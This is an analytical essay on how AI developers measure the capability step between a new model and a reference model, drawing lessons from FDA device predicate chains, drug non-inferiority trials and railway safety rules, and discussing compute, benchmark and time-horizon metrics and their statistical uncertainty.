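Comparing each new model with the last fully assessed one, as Anthropic's old policy did, restarts the count of gains after each full assessment. Developers examine every gain of 6 points, but the final score is still 70. If assessors ask only whether a model is much more dangerous than the last one they assessed, the drift continues in steps of 6 instead of 3. It stops only if they judge each model's risk against a fixed limit. It is probably best to use the last fully assessed model to decide when to test, and a fixed standard to decide whether the result is acceptable.

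### A hip with 95 ancestors

Since 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to clear a new medical device under the 510(k) process if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as its predicate. The FDA may have cleared the predicate the same way, and the chain can go back to devices sold before 1976, many of which nobody had ever assessed for safety. Models from before July 2025 are a similar starting point in the EU Code's Appendix 2.

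In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA records to trace its predicates, the earlier devices used as comparison points for clearance, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. These included 52 versions of the cup that replaces the hip socket. The registry for England and Wales reported in 2010 that about 13 percent of patients with the ASR XL needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

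The chain ended with three metal hips from before 1976. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) recounts that surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because they failed much more often than other hips. Drift was therefore only part of the problem. Comparing the new hip directly with one of those three would have kept the baseline fixed, but it would not have given regulators reason to think the new hip was safe. A fixed baseline is useful for judging safety only if someone has established how safe it was.

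DePuy also relied on what the researchers call a "split predicate". The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large head each resembled a feature of some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. An AI developer could make the same mistake by matching a new model's biological knowledge to one reference model and its ability to work unsupervised to another, even though the new model might be the first to have both.

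*Left to Their Own Devices* describes a purer case of drift. In 2008 the FDA cleared a test that identifies where a tumour originated. Its predicate was software from 2005 that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a 1995 kit for detecting illegal drugs. Each step was defensible because all three products used a computer to compare a sample with a database, but experience with a drug test is poor evidence about a cancer diagnosis.

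Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, looked for such changes using the FDA's product codes, which group devices by purpose and technology, because this is easier than comparing every device's technical details. The ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, contained 50 devices with 15 different codes, from instruments that freeze tissue to ordinary surgical tools. A new code shows where the technology or its use may have changed enough to deserve scrutiny, though it doesn't prove that a device is unsafe. An AI regulator could likewise look for the point in a chain where models first controlled a computer or worked alone for hours.

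### How often the comparisons go wrong

The hip and the tumour test are chosen examples, so they can't show how common the problem is. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that came through the 510(k) process and had the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 44.1 percent had predicates with the same class of recall, and 48.1 percent later became predicates themselves. Devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to face a serious recall as devices whose predicates had none, according to *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals* in Becker's Hospital Review.

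Some of this large difference may come from the kind of product. A device that keeps a patient alive is more likely to face a serious recall than a simple instrument, and so is its predicate. A companion study described by MedTech Dive found that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2 percent more likely than average to be recalled. It also found fewer recalls among new devices that cited older predicates. This gives some support to using older comparison points, although the reason may be that manufacturers cite old predicates for simple, well-understood products.

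*The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* covers 2,118 hip devices approved from 1976 to 2020. Manufacturers had recalled only 34 of them for problems with the design. But 32 of 51 devices approved in the year from May 2019 were connected to at least one of those recalled designs. In so dense a network, a few bad devices can be distant ancestors of most new ones, and a connection several steps back doesn't mean that the new device inherited the fault.

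*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* compared descriptions of devices with those of their predicates and found signs that the standard for equivalence may not have changed since 2003. However, drift can still accumulate without limit when every step is held to the same standard. In the ten-release example, the allowance stays at 5 points throughout.

Finding drift afterwards takes a lot of work. For 77 surgical meshes cleared from 2013 to 2015, *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 771 links among 477 products, and some records didn't identify the predicate. AI developers could avoid this work by publicly naming the reference model for each exemption when they grant it.

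### Drugs that are almost as good

Drug researchers have a more mathematical version of the same problem. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. Researchers choose a margin in advance, and the treatment passes if:

lower end of the 95% confidence interval for (new − standard) > −margin

Suppose the standard treatment cures 82 percent of patients and the margin is 10 points. In principle, a treatment that cures a little over 72 percent could pass and become the new standard, and one that cures 62 percent could then pass against it. Researchers call this "bio-creep". The confidence interval makes such a fast decline unlikely, because a treatment that is worse by the full margin has only about a 2.5 percent chance of passing a well-run trial, but a treatment that is worse by less is more likely to pass.

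Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how often treatments that pass non-inferiority trials are actually worse than the standard. They collected 174 trials from two registers and four leading journals. For each one, they simulated 10,000 trials with the same size and non-inferiority margin, and counted how many of the treatments that passed were truly worse. Their main scenario assumed that 69 percent of all treatments tested were worse than the standard. In the median trial, a treatment that passed then had a 56 percent chance of being worse, and in 64 percent of trials that chance was above one half.

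These figures depend a lot on the scenario. When half of the treatments were worse at the outset, the average chance fell to 36 percent. Gladstone and Vach also counted even tiny losses and simulated single trials rather than following real treatments through several generations. Their study shows that the margins offer weak protection, but it doesn't show that medicine has become less effective.

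The protection can weaken further if patients switch to the other group's treatment, because this makes the two groups' results more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when 10 percent of patients cross over, the chance of wrongly passing a treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. It also simulates four successive treatments that are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent less effective than the original standard, to show how these errors help each one replace the last. In AI, poor elicitation can have the same effect.

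The usual safeguard is to require that a new drug keep at least half of the standard drug's effect over a placebo. But if each new drug becomes the standard for the next, three generations could leave only an eighth of the original effect (0.5³). *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, therefore proposes basing the allowed loss of effect partly on the original placebo trials, which amounts to a fixed comparison point. For studies that look for the shortest effective treatment, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* has researchers test all the lengths in the same trial, rather than test one shorter course, adopt it and then test a still shorter one. An AI developer could similarly run its last five models through the same tests at the same time.

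### The railway principle

Williams and colleagues contrast AI companies' practice with GAMAB, a European transport principle whose name comes from the French for "globally at least as good". Its baseline is the existing state of the art, so the standard for the next system rises whenever railways become safer. The rule doesn't allow a new system to be even slightly worse overall, so the baseline can't become less safe if everyone applies the rule properly. "Globally" means that the comparison covers the whole system, so a train may be worse in one respect if it makes up for it in another.

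A moving baseline therefore becomes a problem when each step may add a little risk, or when the products being compared grow more dangerous over time.

### Where the analogies fail

A safer train can replace an older one and do the same job. A new AI model usually does more than the old one, and the old one often stays in use. If applied strictly to AI, GAMAB would block any model with more dangerous abilities unless better safeguards made up for them. That may be a sensible rule, but it would be far more restrictive for AI than for trains.

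Drift in drug trials also runs in the opposite direction from drift in AI. A drug that gradually becomes less effective is worse for everyone, including its maker, whose reputation suffers. An AI model usually becomes more dangerous because it is becoming more useful, and its developer wants large gains. Drug trials can also pass treatments that are better than the standard, so some of the errors cancel out. The steps add up much more reliably in AI because abilities have mostly increased. In this respect, the medical evidence probably understates the danger of drift in AI.

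The comparison with hip implants may overstate the danger in another respect. Removing an implant requires surgery, but a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers or add a filter within hours, unless it has released the weights. Hip failures, however, are common enough to count. Australia's registry detected the ASR XL's high failure rate within months of the device's clearance in the United States. AI catastrophes are rare, and no registry could detect a rise in their probability from 1 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000 before one happened. AI developers therefore have to prevent drift and can't rely on discovering it from the results, as device regulators sometimes can.

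The medical cases also involve an outside regulator that decides whether two products are equivalent, whereas AI developers mostly decide this for themselves. But outside review isn't enough if the full assessment behind it is weak. Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the hip, notes in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even the FDA's stricter approval process doesn't always include randomised trials.

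### When the fixed point gets old

Critics of a fixed baseline can argue that it doesn't describe the choice a developer faces, and for a single decision about whether to release one model, they are right. In the earlier example, the new model adds 40 points to what novices could do in 2023, but only 5 to what they can do today. If the developer withholds it, novices will still have the other 35.

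A developer that expects to release ten models is choosing a policy as well as deciding on each release. If it approves every 3-point increase because each one makes little difference, it has chosen a total increase of 30 points. The same applies to an industry or a government, which can influence all the releases. The more decisions a person or institution can affect, the more accurately a fixed baseline describes what they are choosing.

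The Frontier Model Forum's more practical objection is that a fixed standard could handicap careful developers. This is a strong argument against a fixed limit on risk, but not against reporting how far risk has risen from a fixed point, which takes little effort and doesn't oblige a company to stop. The Forum suggests a possible compromise in which developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information for others to do the same. That would prevent a company from falling behind its peers, but the commitment would become easier to meet if the peers' standards slipped.

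A baseline gets harder to measure as it ages. In an uplift trial with a pre-AI baseline, the control group should resemble people who have never relied on modern AI, and such people are becoming hard to recruit, especially among students and scientists. Taking AI away from people who are used to it doesn't solve the problem, because using AI may have changed how well they work without it. Suppose a control group scored 30 on some task in 2023. A group today might score 24 because its members are out of practice at working without AI, which would exaggerate the new model's effect by 6 points. Or it might score 35 because they have learned from AI, which would hide 5 points of the effect.

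Some participants may also use AI secretly, much as patients in drug trials switch treatments. If a share *c* of the control group secretly uses a model just as good as the one under test, and gains as much from it, the trial will find:

measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift

If the true uplift were 25 points and one in five participants cheated, the researchers would measure an uplift of 20 points. Supervised rooms and restricted computers would help prevent cheating, but they make it harder to run trials that last for weeks.

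Researchers could instead reuse the results of control groups from 2023. They would then estimate a new model's total effect indirectly, by adding its advantage over an older model to the older model's previously measured advantage over no AI. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* warns that this method can mislead in drug research, because a drug's advantage over a placebo may be smaller now than when researchers last measured it. The old AI results could also be outdated, because people have become better at using these tools and the internet available to the control group has changed.

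Outside testers also lose access to old models when companies retire them. The strongest models of 2023 were closed, so only their developers could keep them running. Developers can preserve the weights, and researchers can save the questions, settings and answers from old tests. A baseline defined by what people could do, like the one in Anthropic's weapons threshold, also depends less on any particular model than one defined by a benchmark score.

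These difficulties don't justify reporting only the more recent comparison. A developer can publish both, which is more informative than publishing either alone. If a model adds little risk against both baselines, there is little cause for concern. If it adds a lot against both, the developer has reason to strengthen the model's safeguards or delay its release. The decision is harder when a model adds 5 points to today's risk but 40 points to the risk in 2023. Withholding that model would achieve little, but the total increase may already call for action by governments or by all developers together. Alaga and Chen want companies to prepare for this situation. If the developer reported only the 5 points, readers would not learn about the larger increase since 2023.

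A fixed baseline may eventually need a new date because the old evidence has become too unreliable to use. The developer should then publish results against both dates for at least one round of reports, so that the change doesn't hide the increase since the old date.

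## How large a step counts as a jump

Developers change their models constantly, so a rule that compares a new model with another has to specify how big a difference matters. Policies and laws do this in six main ways.

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The computing work that went into the model | Better algorithms and data, tools, prompting | The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 |
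| Effective compute | Hardware and algorithms together | Most gains from fine-tuning and tools | Anthropic until 2026, early OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies |
| Benchmark points | Performance on one kind of task | How much harder or more dangerous the next point is | The EU Code |
| Combined capability index | General ability across many tests | A large gain in one dangerous skill | Anthropic, Epoch AI |
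| Length of task completed | How much skilled human work a model can do in one piece | Most work outside software | METR |
| A word such as "material" | Anything an assessor thinks relevant | A result that outsiders can predict or check | Google DeepMind, Anthropic since 2026, the EU Code |

None of these units converts reliably into another. A "fourfold" gain can be in effective compute or in the length of task a model completes, and a model may make one gain without the other.

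### Compute, raw and effective

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It suits regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But a developer that finds a better training method can get a much more capable model from the same number of operations. Effective compute accounts for such improvements.

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the time needed for a step of size *k* is:

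months = 12 × ln *k* / ln *g*

In the illustration in Anthropic's current policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so *g* is 9. A 4x step then takes 12 × ln 4 / ln 9, or about 7.6 months. A 4x step in raw compute alone, which triples each year, takes about 15 months. Anthropic uses the same illustration to define doubling the rate of progress as two years of growth in one year. Growth is then 9 × 9, or 81-fold, per year, and a 4x step takes less than four months.

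If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows only threefold (√9) in six months, so the six-month condition in Anthropic's old policy would normally have been met before the 4x condition. At a steady pace, effective compute would have to grow more than 16-fold a year for the 4x condition to be met first. The 4x condition was therefore mainly useful for catching sudden jumps. The ninefold figure is only an example, and Anthropic doesn't present it as a measurement of its own progress.

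### Points on a test and points on an index

A higher benchmark score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better it is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares benchmark points with degrees Celsius. One more degree always means the same amount of extra heat, but one more point can mean a small or a very large gain in ability. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may matter more than all the earlier gains. For scientific discovery, the important step may be succeeding even occasionally.

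A combined index tries to solve this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

expected score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the models' results at once. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A model one unit below that level scores 27 percent, a model two units above it scores 88 percent, and a model three units above it scores 95 percent. Gains from 27 to 50 percent and from 88 to 95 percent therefore both count as one unit, although the first is 23 points and the second is 7.

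This allows for the lack of room near the top of a test, but the size of a unit depends on the curve that the index's designers chose. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data about as well, but concedes that using one would leave the broad picture much the same. Lewis worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. A steady rise in the index may therefore partly reflect changes in the tests. The scale is also arbitrary. GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on Epoch's index and now scores 150, so a rule with a five-point limit has to name the version of the index.

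The larger problem for safety rules is that an index averages results across many benchmarks. If only one of a hundred benchmarks tests virology, a model could become far better at virology with almost no change in its overall score. An index can help show that a model is unusually strong in general, but it is poor evidence that the model has gained no dangerous skill.

### Hours of human work

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures ability by how long tasks take people. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR then runs the model on it six times. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it succeeds half the time. In METR's approach, a curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer:

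log-odds of success = *α* − *β* × log₂(human time)

The value *α* rises with the model's ability, and *β* determines how quickly success falls with task length. Success is 50 percent when the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). Equal gains in *α* therefore multiply the horizon by equal factors, so people usually describe progress on this measure in doublings.

METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The average step between two releases is then:

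step = 2^(months between them / 3.6)

The step is about 1.3 times over six weeks, 1.8 times over three months, 3.2 times over six months, and ten times over a year. If a developer releases a model every six weeks, a rule that requires a doubling since the last release will normally never apply, but the same rule will easily apply if the comparison is with a model six months old. The yearly factor is close to the ninefold growth in Anthropic's illustration only by coincidence, since METR measures human working time and Anthropic measures effective compute.

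Increasing a model's time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumed. The finding mainly affects comparisons between older models, because the best models passed 30 minutes long ago. A similar range of nearly equal difficulty could exist among the longest tasks, but there are so few of them that it would be hard to detect.

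Measuring steps in hours would be worse than measuring them in factors. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 about 12, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Lewis observes that if an hour were a fixed amount of ability, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the 5-hour estimate for Opus 4.5 were exact, the figure for Opus 4.6 could have been anywhere from 1.1 to 13 times as high. Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, so the results gave little information about the upper limit of its ability. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks. The November results use harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours.

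The pace of progress is better established than any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error changes both models' horizons by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same. A rule based on that ratio is therefore safer than a fixed limit in hours, provided both models are tested on the same tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for existing models changed somewhat, although most stayed within the old margins of error.

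Time horizons are also measured mostly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons for different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A doubled horizon in software is a good reason to test a model's biological abilities again, but it can't show how much those abilities have changed.

### How large a difference chance can produce

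Some rules, including the EU Code's exemption for similarly safe models, depend on a new model scoring no higher than a reference model. Suppose each model attempts 200 tasks and solves about 60 percent. If the results are independent, the uncertainty is:

- standard error of one score = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 3.5 points
- standard error of the difference = 3.5 × √2 = 4.9 points
- 95 percent range for the difference = ±1.96 × 4.9 = ±9.6 points

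Two equally capable models can therefore score almost 10 points apart by chance. A developer who counted only larger differences as real would dismiss many genuine improvements as noise.

Using the same tasks for both models helps, because neither can get an easier set by luck. If the first model alone solves 10 percent of the 200 tasks and the second alone solves another 10 percent, the range for the difference between their scores shrinks to about ±6.2 points. Running each task several times also helps, but it doesn't make the 200 tasks more representative of everything an attacker might attempt.

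Suppose *β* in METR's formula is 0.6. Six weeks of ordinary progress, a step of 1.3 times, then raises a model's success rate on tasks at its predecessor's horizon from 50 percent to about 56 percent. Six months of progress, a step of 3.2 times, raises it to about 73 percent. On 200 such tasks, the six-week gain can easily be too small to distinguish from noise, but the six-month gain should be visible.

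Two models can differ substantially even when a test finds "no significant difference" between them. Suppose the reference model scores 60 percent on 200 tasks and the new one scores 68 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +17 points. Because the interval includes zero, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the new model could be as much as 17 points better. Even if its true advantage were 8 points, a test of this size would detect it only about 39 percent of the time. With only 20 tasks, chance differences could reach 30 points. A developer that has to show only "no significant increase" therefore benefits from running a small test.

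A non-inferiority test, as in drug trials, avoids this problem by making the developer provide positive evidence. For dangerous abilities the direction is reversed, and the developer has to show that the new model isn't *better* by more than a preset margin:

upper end of the 95% confidence interval for (new − reference) < margin

Suppose the margin is 5 points. If both models score 60 percent on 200 tasks, the difference is zero, but the upper end of the interval is 9.6, so the new model fails. This doesn't mean that it is more dangerous, only that the test is too small to rule that out. A larger test makes it easier for a model that really is no better to pass:

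| Number of tasks | Range due to chance | Highest score that passes if the reference scores 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.6 points | about 55% |
| 800 | ±4.8 points | about 60% |
| 1,500 | ±3.5 points | about 61.5% |
| 5,000 | ±1.9 points | about 63% |

With 1,500 tasks, an equally capable model has about an 80 percent chance of passing. If it has to pass five independent benchmarks at those odds, it has only about a one-in-three chance of passing them all (0.8⁵). A margin of 2 points would require more than 9,000 tasks for the same 80 percent chance on a single benchmark. Few tests of dangerous abilities are that large, so many honest comparisons will be inconclusive. If an inconclusive comparison was meant to justify an exemption, the model should get the full assessment.

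The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, based on how much extra ability would matter to an attacker. Basing it on the noise in the test would reward developers for using poor tests, because the noisiest test would get the widest margin. Raising an alarm should require less evidence than concluding that a model is better. A model that scores 68 percent against another model's 60 hasn't been shown to be better, but an 8-point gain in a dangerous field is reason enough to run more tests.

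### Claude Mythos Preview against Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the gap between it and Opus 4.6 varied widely from test to test. These results come from Anthropic's system card, except for the Firefox figures. Those come from *Overview*, an online summary of the card, which gives them in words.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known software flaws (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
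| Exploiting flaws in Firefox 147 | 15.2% | 84% |
| Speeding up a computing kernel, standard tools | 190× | 399× |
| Speeding up language-model training | 34× | 52× |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| An internal set of AI research tasks | 0.612 | 0.65 |
| Insights rediscovered from unpublished research | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The two models appear similar on the internal research tasks, but Mythos Preview appears far more capable in Firefox. A developer could honestly describe the step as modest or enormous, depending on which result they chose to report.

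CyberGym gives a model a short description of a known flaw in real software and asks it to reproduce the flaw. The score comes from one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks. Assuming the two sets of results are independent, the 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is clearly real. Opus 4.6's 2-point lead over the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same test could be chance.

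The Firefox test measures whether models can exploit flaws as well as find them. Anthropic gave the models 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser, and ran five trials for each category. With some of the browser's defences removed, the models had to choose a promising crash and turn it into an attack that could copy a secret file. They got half credit for partial control and full credit for full control, which meant running their own code. Mythos Preview achieved full control in 72.4 percent of trials.

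These 250 trials are much less independent than they look, because almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash it started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs, Mythos Preview was still ahead, and Sonnet 4.6 did better than before, apparently because it no longer wasted effort on two bugs it could recognise but not exploit. Across both versions, Mythos Preview could use four distinct bugs reliably, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and that unreliably. This comparison is less dramatic than 84 percent against 15, but it probably better reflects how broad the improvement was.

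A test that requires several steps in a row can turn a moderate gain into a large one. If an attack has five stages and a model succeeds at each 70 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). At 95 percent per stage, it completes the whole attack 77 percent of the time. Both ways of describing the gain are correct. A defender should care most about the success rate for whole attacks, while someone forecasting the next model may learn more from the rates for individual stages.

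A headline result can also exaggerate the step. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. But *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post on the results, points out that "finishing" meant completing all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts, and that Opus 4.6 had already come very close. A small improvement can therefore be enough to make a model the first to finish.

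The size of a step depends on the unit, even within one test. On the kernel task, Mythos Preview's program was about twice as fast as Opus 4.6's. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Opus 4.6 fell just short of the 8-hour mark and Mythos Preview passed the 40-hour mark, so the step measured in hours was at least fivefold. Better tools more than made up for the difference between the models, since Opus 4.6 had reached a 427-fold speedup with experimental tools, more than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard ones.

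Some tests could no longer show any improvement. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges from a hacking benchmark called Cybench in each of ten tries, so no later model could score higher. Anthropic no longer considers that benchmark informative enough for its strongest models.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen public cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill. The combined result is better evidence than any single test, since one odd benchmark can't determine it. Anthropic found that the recent rate of improvement on its own general index was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it divided the two periods. Most of the index's benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which makes the model's score particularly uncertain.

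The old 4x rule was written to catch large jumps, but it might have narrowly missed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its abilities. The model's 8-point gain on that index equalled about six months of normal progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, six months of progress is a threefold gain, which is below the rule's threshold. This calculation is rough, and the rule used tests in risky domains, where the gain may have been larger than on a general index.

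### The steps of autumn 2026

The next generation brought smaller steps. On METR's trend, the average gain over the 84 days between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 would be about 1.7 times. Anthropic's system card says Mythos 5.1 and the related Fable 5.1 have the strongest overall cybersecurity abilities of any models the company had released. Across Anthropic's internal tests, they "meet or exceed" the performance of Mythos 5, which means they only matched it on some tests.

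Mythos 5.1 looks like a much larger advance when compared with Claude Opus 5. It substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests in the card, including the Firefox test. Under a standard stated in words, "substantially outperforms" might lead to a new assessment, while "meets or exceeds" would be an ordinary description of an update.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress inside the company with unusual access, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main finding that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers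 to a doubled rate of progress. The interval extends well below and well above two, so even an exact numerical threshold can leave room for argument about whether it has been met.

Acceleration also shortens the time a given step seems to represent. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, that two of Anthropic's internal models were 1.6 to 1.7 index points ahead of public models from the same dates. That lead is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year, but would have been more than five weeks at the earlier pace of about 16. The 8-point gain of Mythos Preview represented six months of progress at the old pace but would represent little more than three at the new one.

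If a rule defines a jump as a certain number of months of progress, the amount of new ability it permits grows as AI progress speeds up. That seems backwards, because assessors have less time to understand each gain when gains come faster. A limit in index points avoids this problem, although it needs updating as benchmarks change. A developer could use months to explain a step to the public and points to decide whether to test.

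### When a modified model counts as new

Lawmakers face a related problem when they decide whether a modified model counts as an update to the existing model or as a new one with its own legal duties.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 measure the size of a modification by its training compute. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than one-third as much compute as training the original did. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, because this threshold is high, most companies that fine-tune or adapt a model do not take on a provider's obligations.

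According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier becomes the provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the guidelines assume such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For example, if the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit for the modifier is 10²⁵. A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is a third of the limit in the example. For other general-purpose models, it uses a third of 10²³.

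The guideline's threshold of one-third extra compute and Anthropic's old 4x threshold measure different things, although a step of 1.33 times sounds much stricter. Removing a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of the original training compute and still make the model far more dangerous in a criminal's hands. A company could also use half the original compute to teach a model several minor languages without adding much risk. The guideline makes sense as a simple way to decide who should carry a provider's duties, but it is a poor measure of how much the danger has changed.

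The one-third threshold also doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that whatever the original provider later builds on the same large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, never a new model. If a developer spends half the original training compute on further training, the result is legally the same model, but an outside company that did the same work would become the provider of a new one. The original developer already has a provider's duties and keeps them for the model's whole life, so this is less lenient than it sounds. But it means that the one-third threshold can't show whether a developer's latest update is a jump.

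California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law gives no number or definition for "substantially". It does define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications, but that threshold determines which models the law covers, not how large a modification must be.

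California's rule applies to a developer's own updates, which the European one-third guideline leaves out, but the developer must judge whether an update is large enough. It could reasonably consider new abilities, weaker safeguards or access to new tools, none of which would show up in a compute figure. Major developers usually publish a system card with each named release anyway. That judgment matters most when a company improves a model without renaming it, because the public may not know there was anything to report.

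### Words and numbers together

Under verbal standards such as "substantially", "significantly" and "material", an assessor who sees a model turn browser bugs into working attacks can call that a significant step, even if the model's general index has barely moved. A numerical rule would capture it only if somebody had thought of the right test beforehand. The disadvantage of verbal standards is that two competent assessors can disagree about the same results, and the one who decides usually works for the company that wants to release the model.

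A rule can combine a number with a verbal test or with someone's judgment. The European guidelines use a verbal test and a number above which a change is presumed significant. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined its 4x figure with the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion to order a full assessment. In both cases the number limits how loosely anyone can interpret the words, which still cover changes that the number misses. For this to work in safety rules, an assessor should be able to call for more testing after a small measured step, but not to excuse a model that has passed the number.

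The right number also depends on how close the reference model already was to a dangerous level. Suppose a capability threshold lies at a score of 70, and the developer keeps a safety margin of 10 points for noise and imperfect tests. The largest step that needs no full assessment is then:

allowed step = 70 − 10 − reference model's score

If the reference model scored 40, the new one can gain 20 points before it needs a full assessment, but if the reference scored 58, the limit is 2 points, which a test with 200 tasks can't measure. Comparing the new model with the older one then saves no work, and the developer should assess the new model directly.

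## Choosing and measuring the reference model

Before calculating a step, a developer has to choose a reference model and measure it. The choice of reference and the method of measurement can each change the verdict on the same new model.

### One new model, four references

Suppose a company's new model scores 72 on a set of hacking exercises and 60 on a test of biology protocols. The company treats a gain of up to 3 points over the reference model as no advance and a gain of more than 15 as a large jump. The reference could be the company's own last release, a model that only its staff use, the best model a rival sells, or the best model anyone can download. Assume for now that all scores are accurate.

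| Reference model | Hacking | Verdict | Biology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last release | 54 | Large jump (+18) | 55 | Moderate step (+5) |
| Strongest unreleased model | 73 | No step (−1) | 52 | Moderate step (+8) |
| Best rival model | 66 | Moderate step (+6) | 61 | No step (−1) |
| Best downloadable model | 47 | Large jump (+25) | 41 | Large jump (+19) |

In hacking, the new model is far ahead of the last release but no step beyond the unreleased model that staff already use. In biology, it is ahead of every reference model except the rival's, because the company trained its unreleased model mainly for programming. A company that wanted a quiet release could cite the unreleased model for hacking and the rival's for biology, and report "no step" in both, even though the new model is clearly ahead of each of the four reference models in at least one field. Regulators cleared DePuy's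 hip implant on a similar "split predicate", in which different earlier products serve as the reference for different features.

All four comparisons are legitimate, but they inform different decisions. Comparing the new model with the company's last release shows what its customers would gain, and comparing it with the rival's model shows what they could get by switching. The comparison with the downloadable model shows how much help the new one adds beyond what is already available and can't be withdrawn. The comparison with the unreleased model shows whether staff already have experience with this level of ability, which matters for safety inside the company but hardly at all for the public.

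On Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Partners with access to Mythos Preview had already gotten most of the improvement in April.

### What makes a good reference

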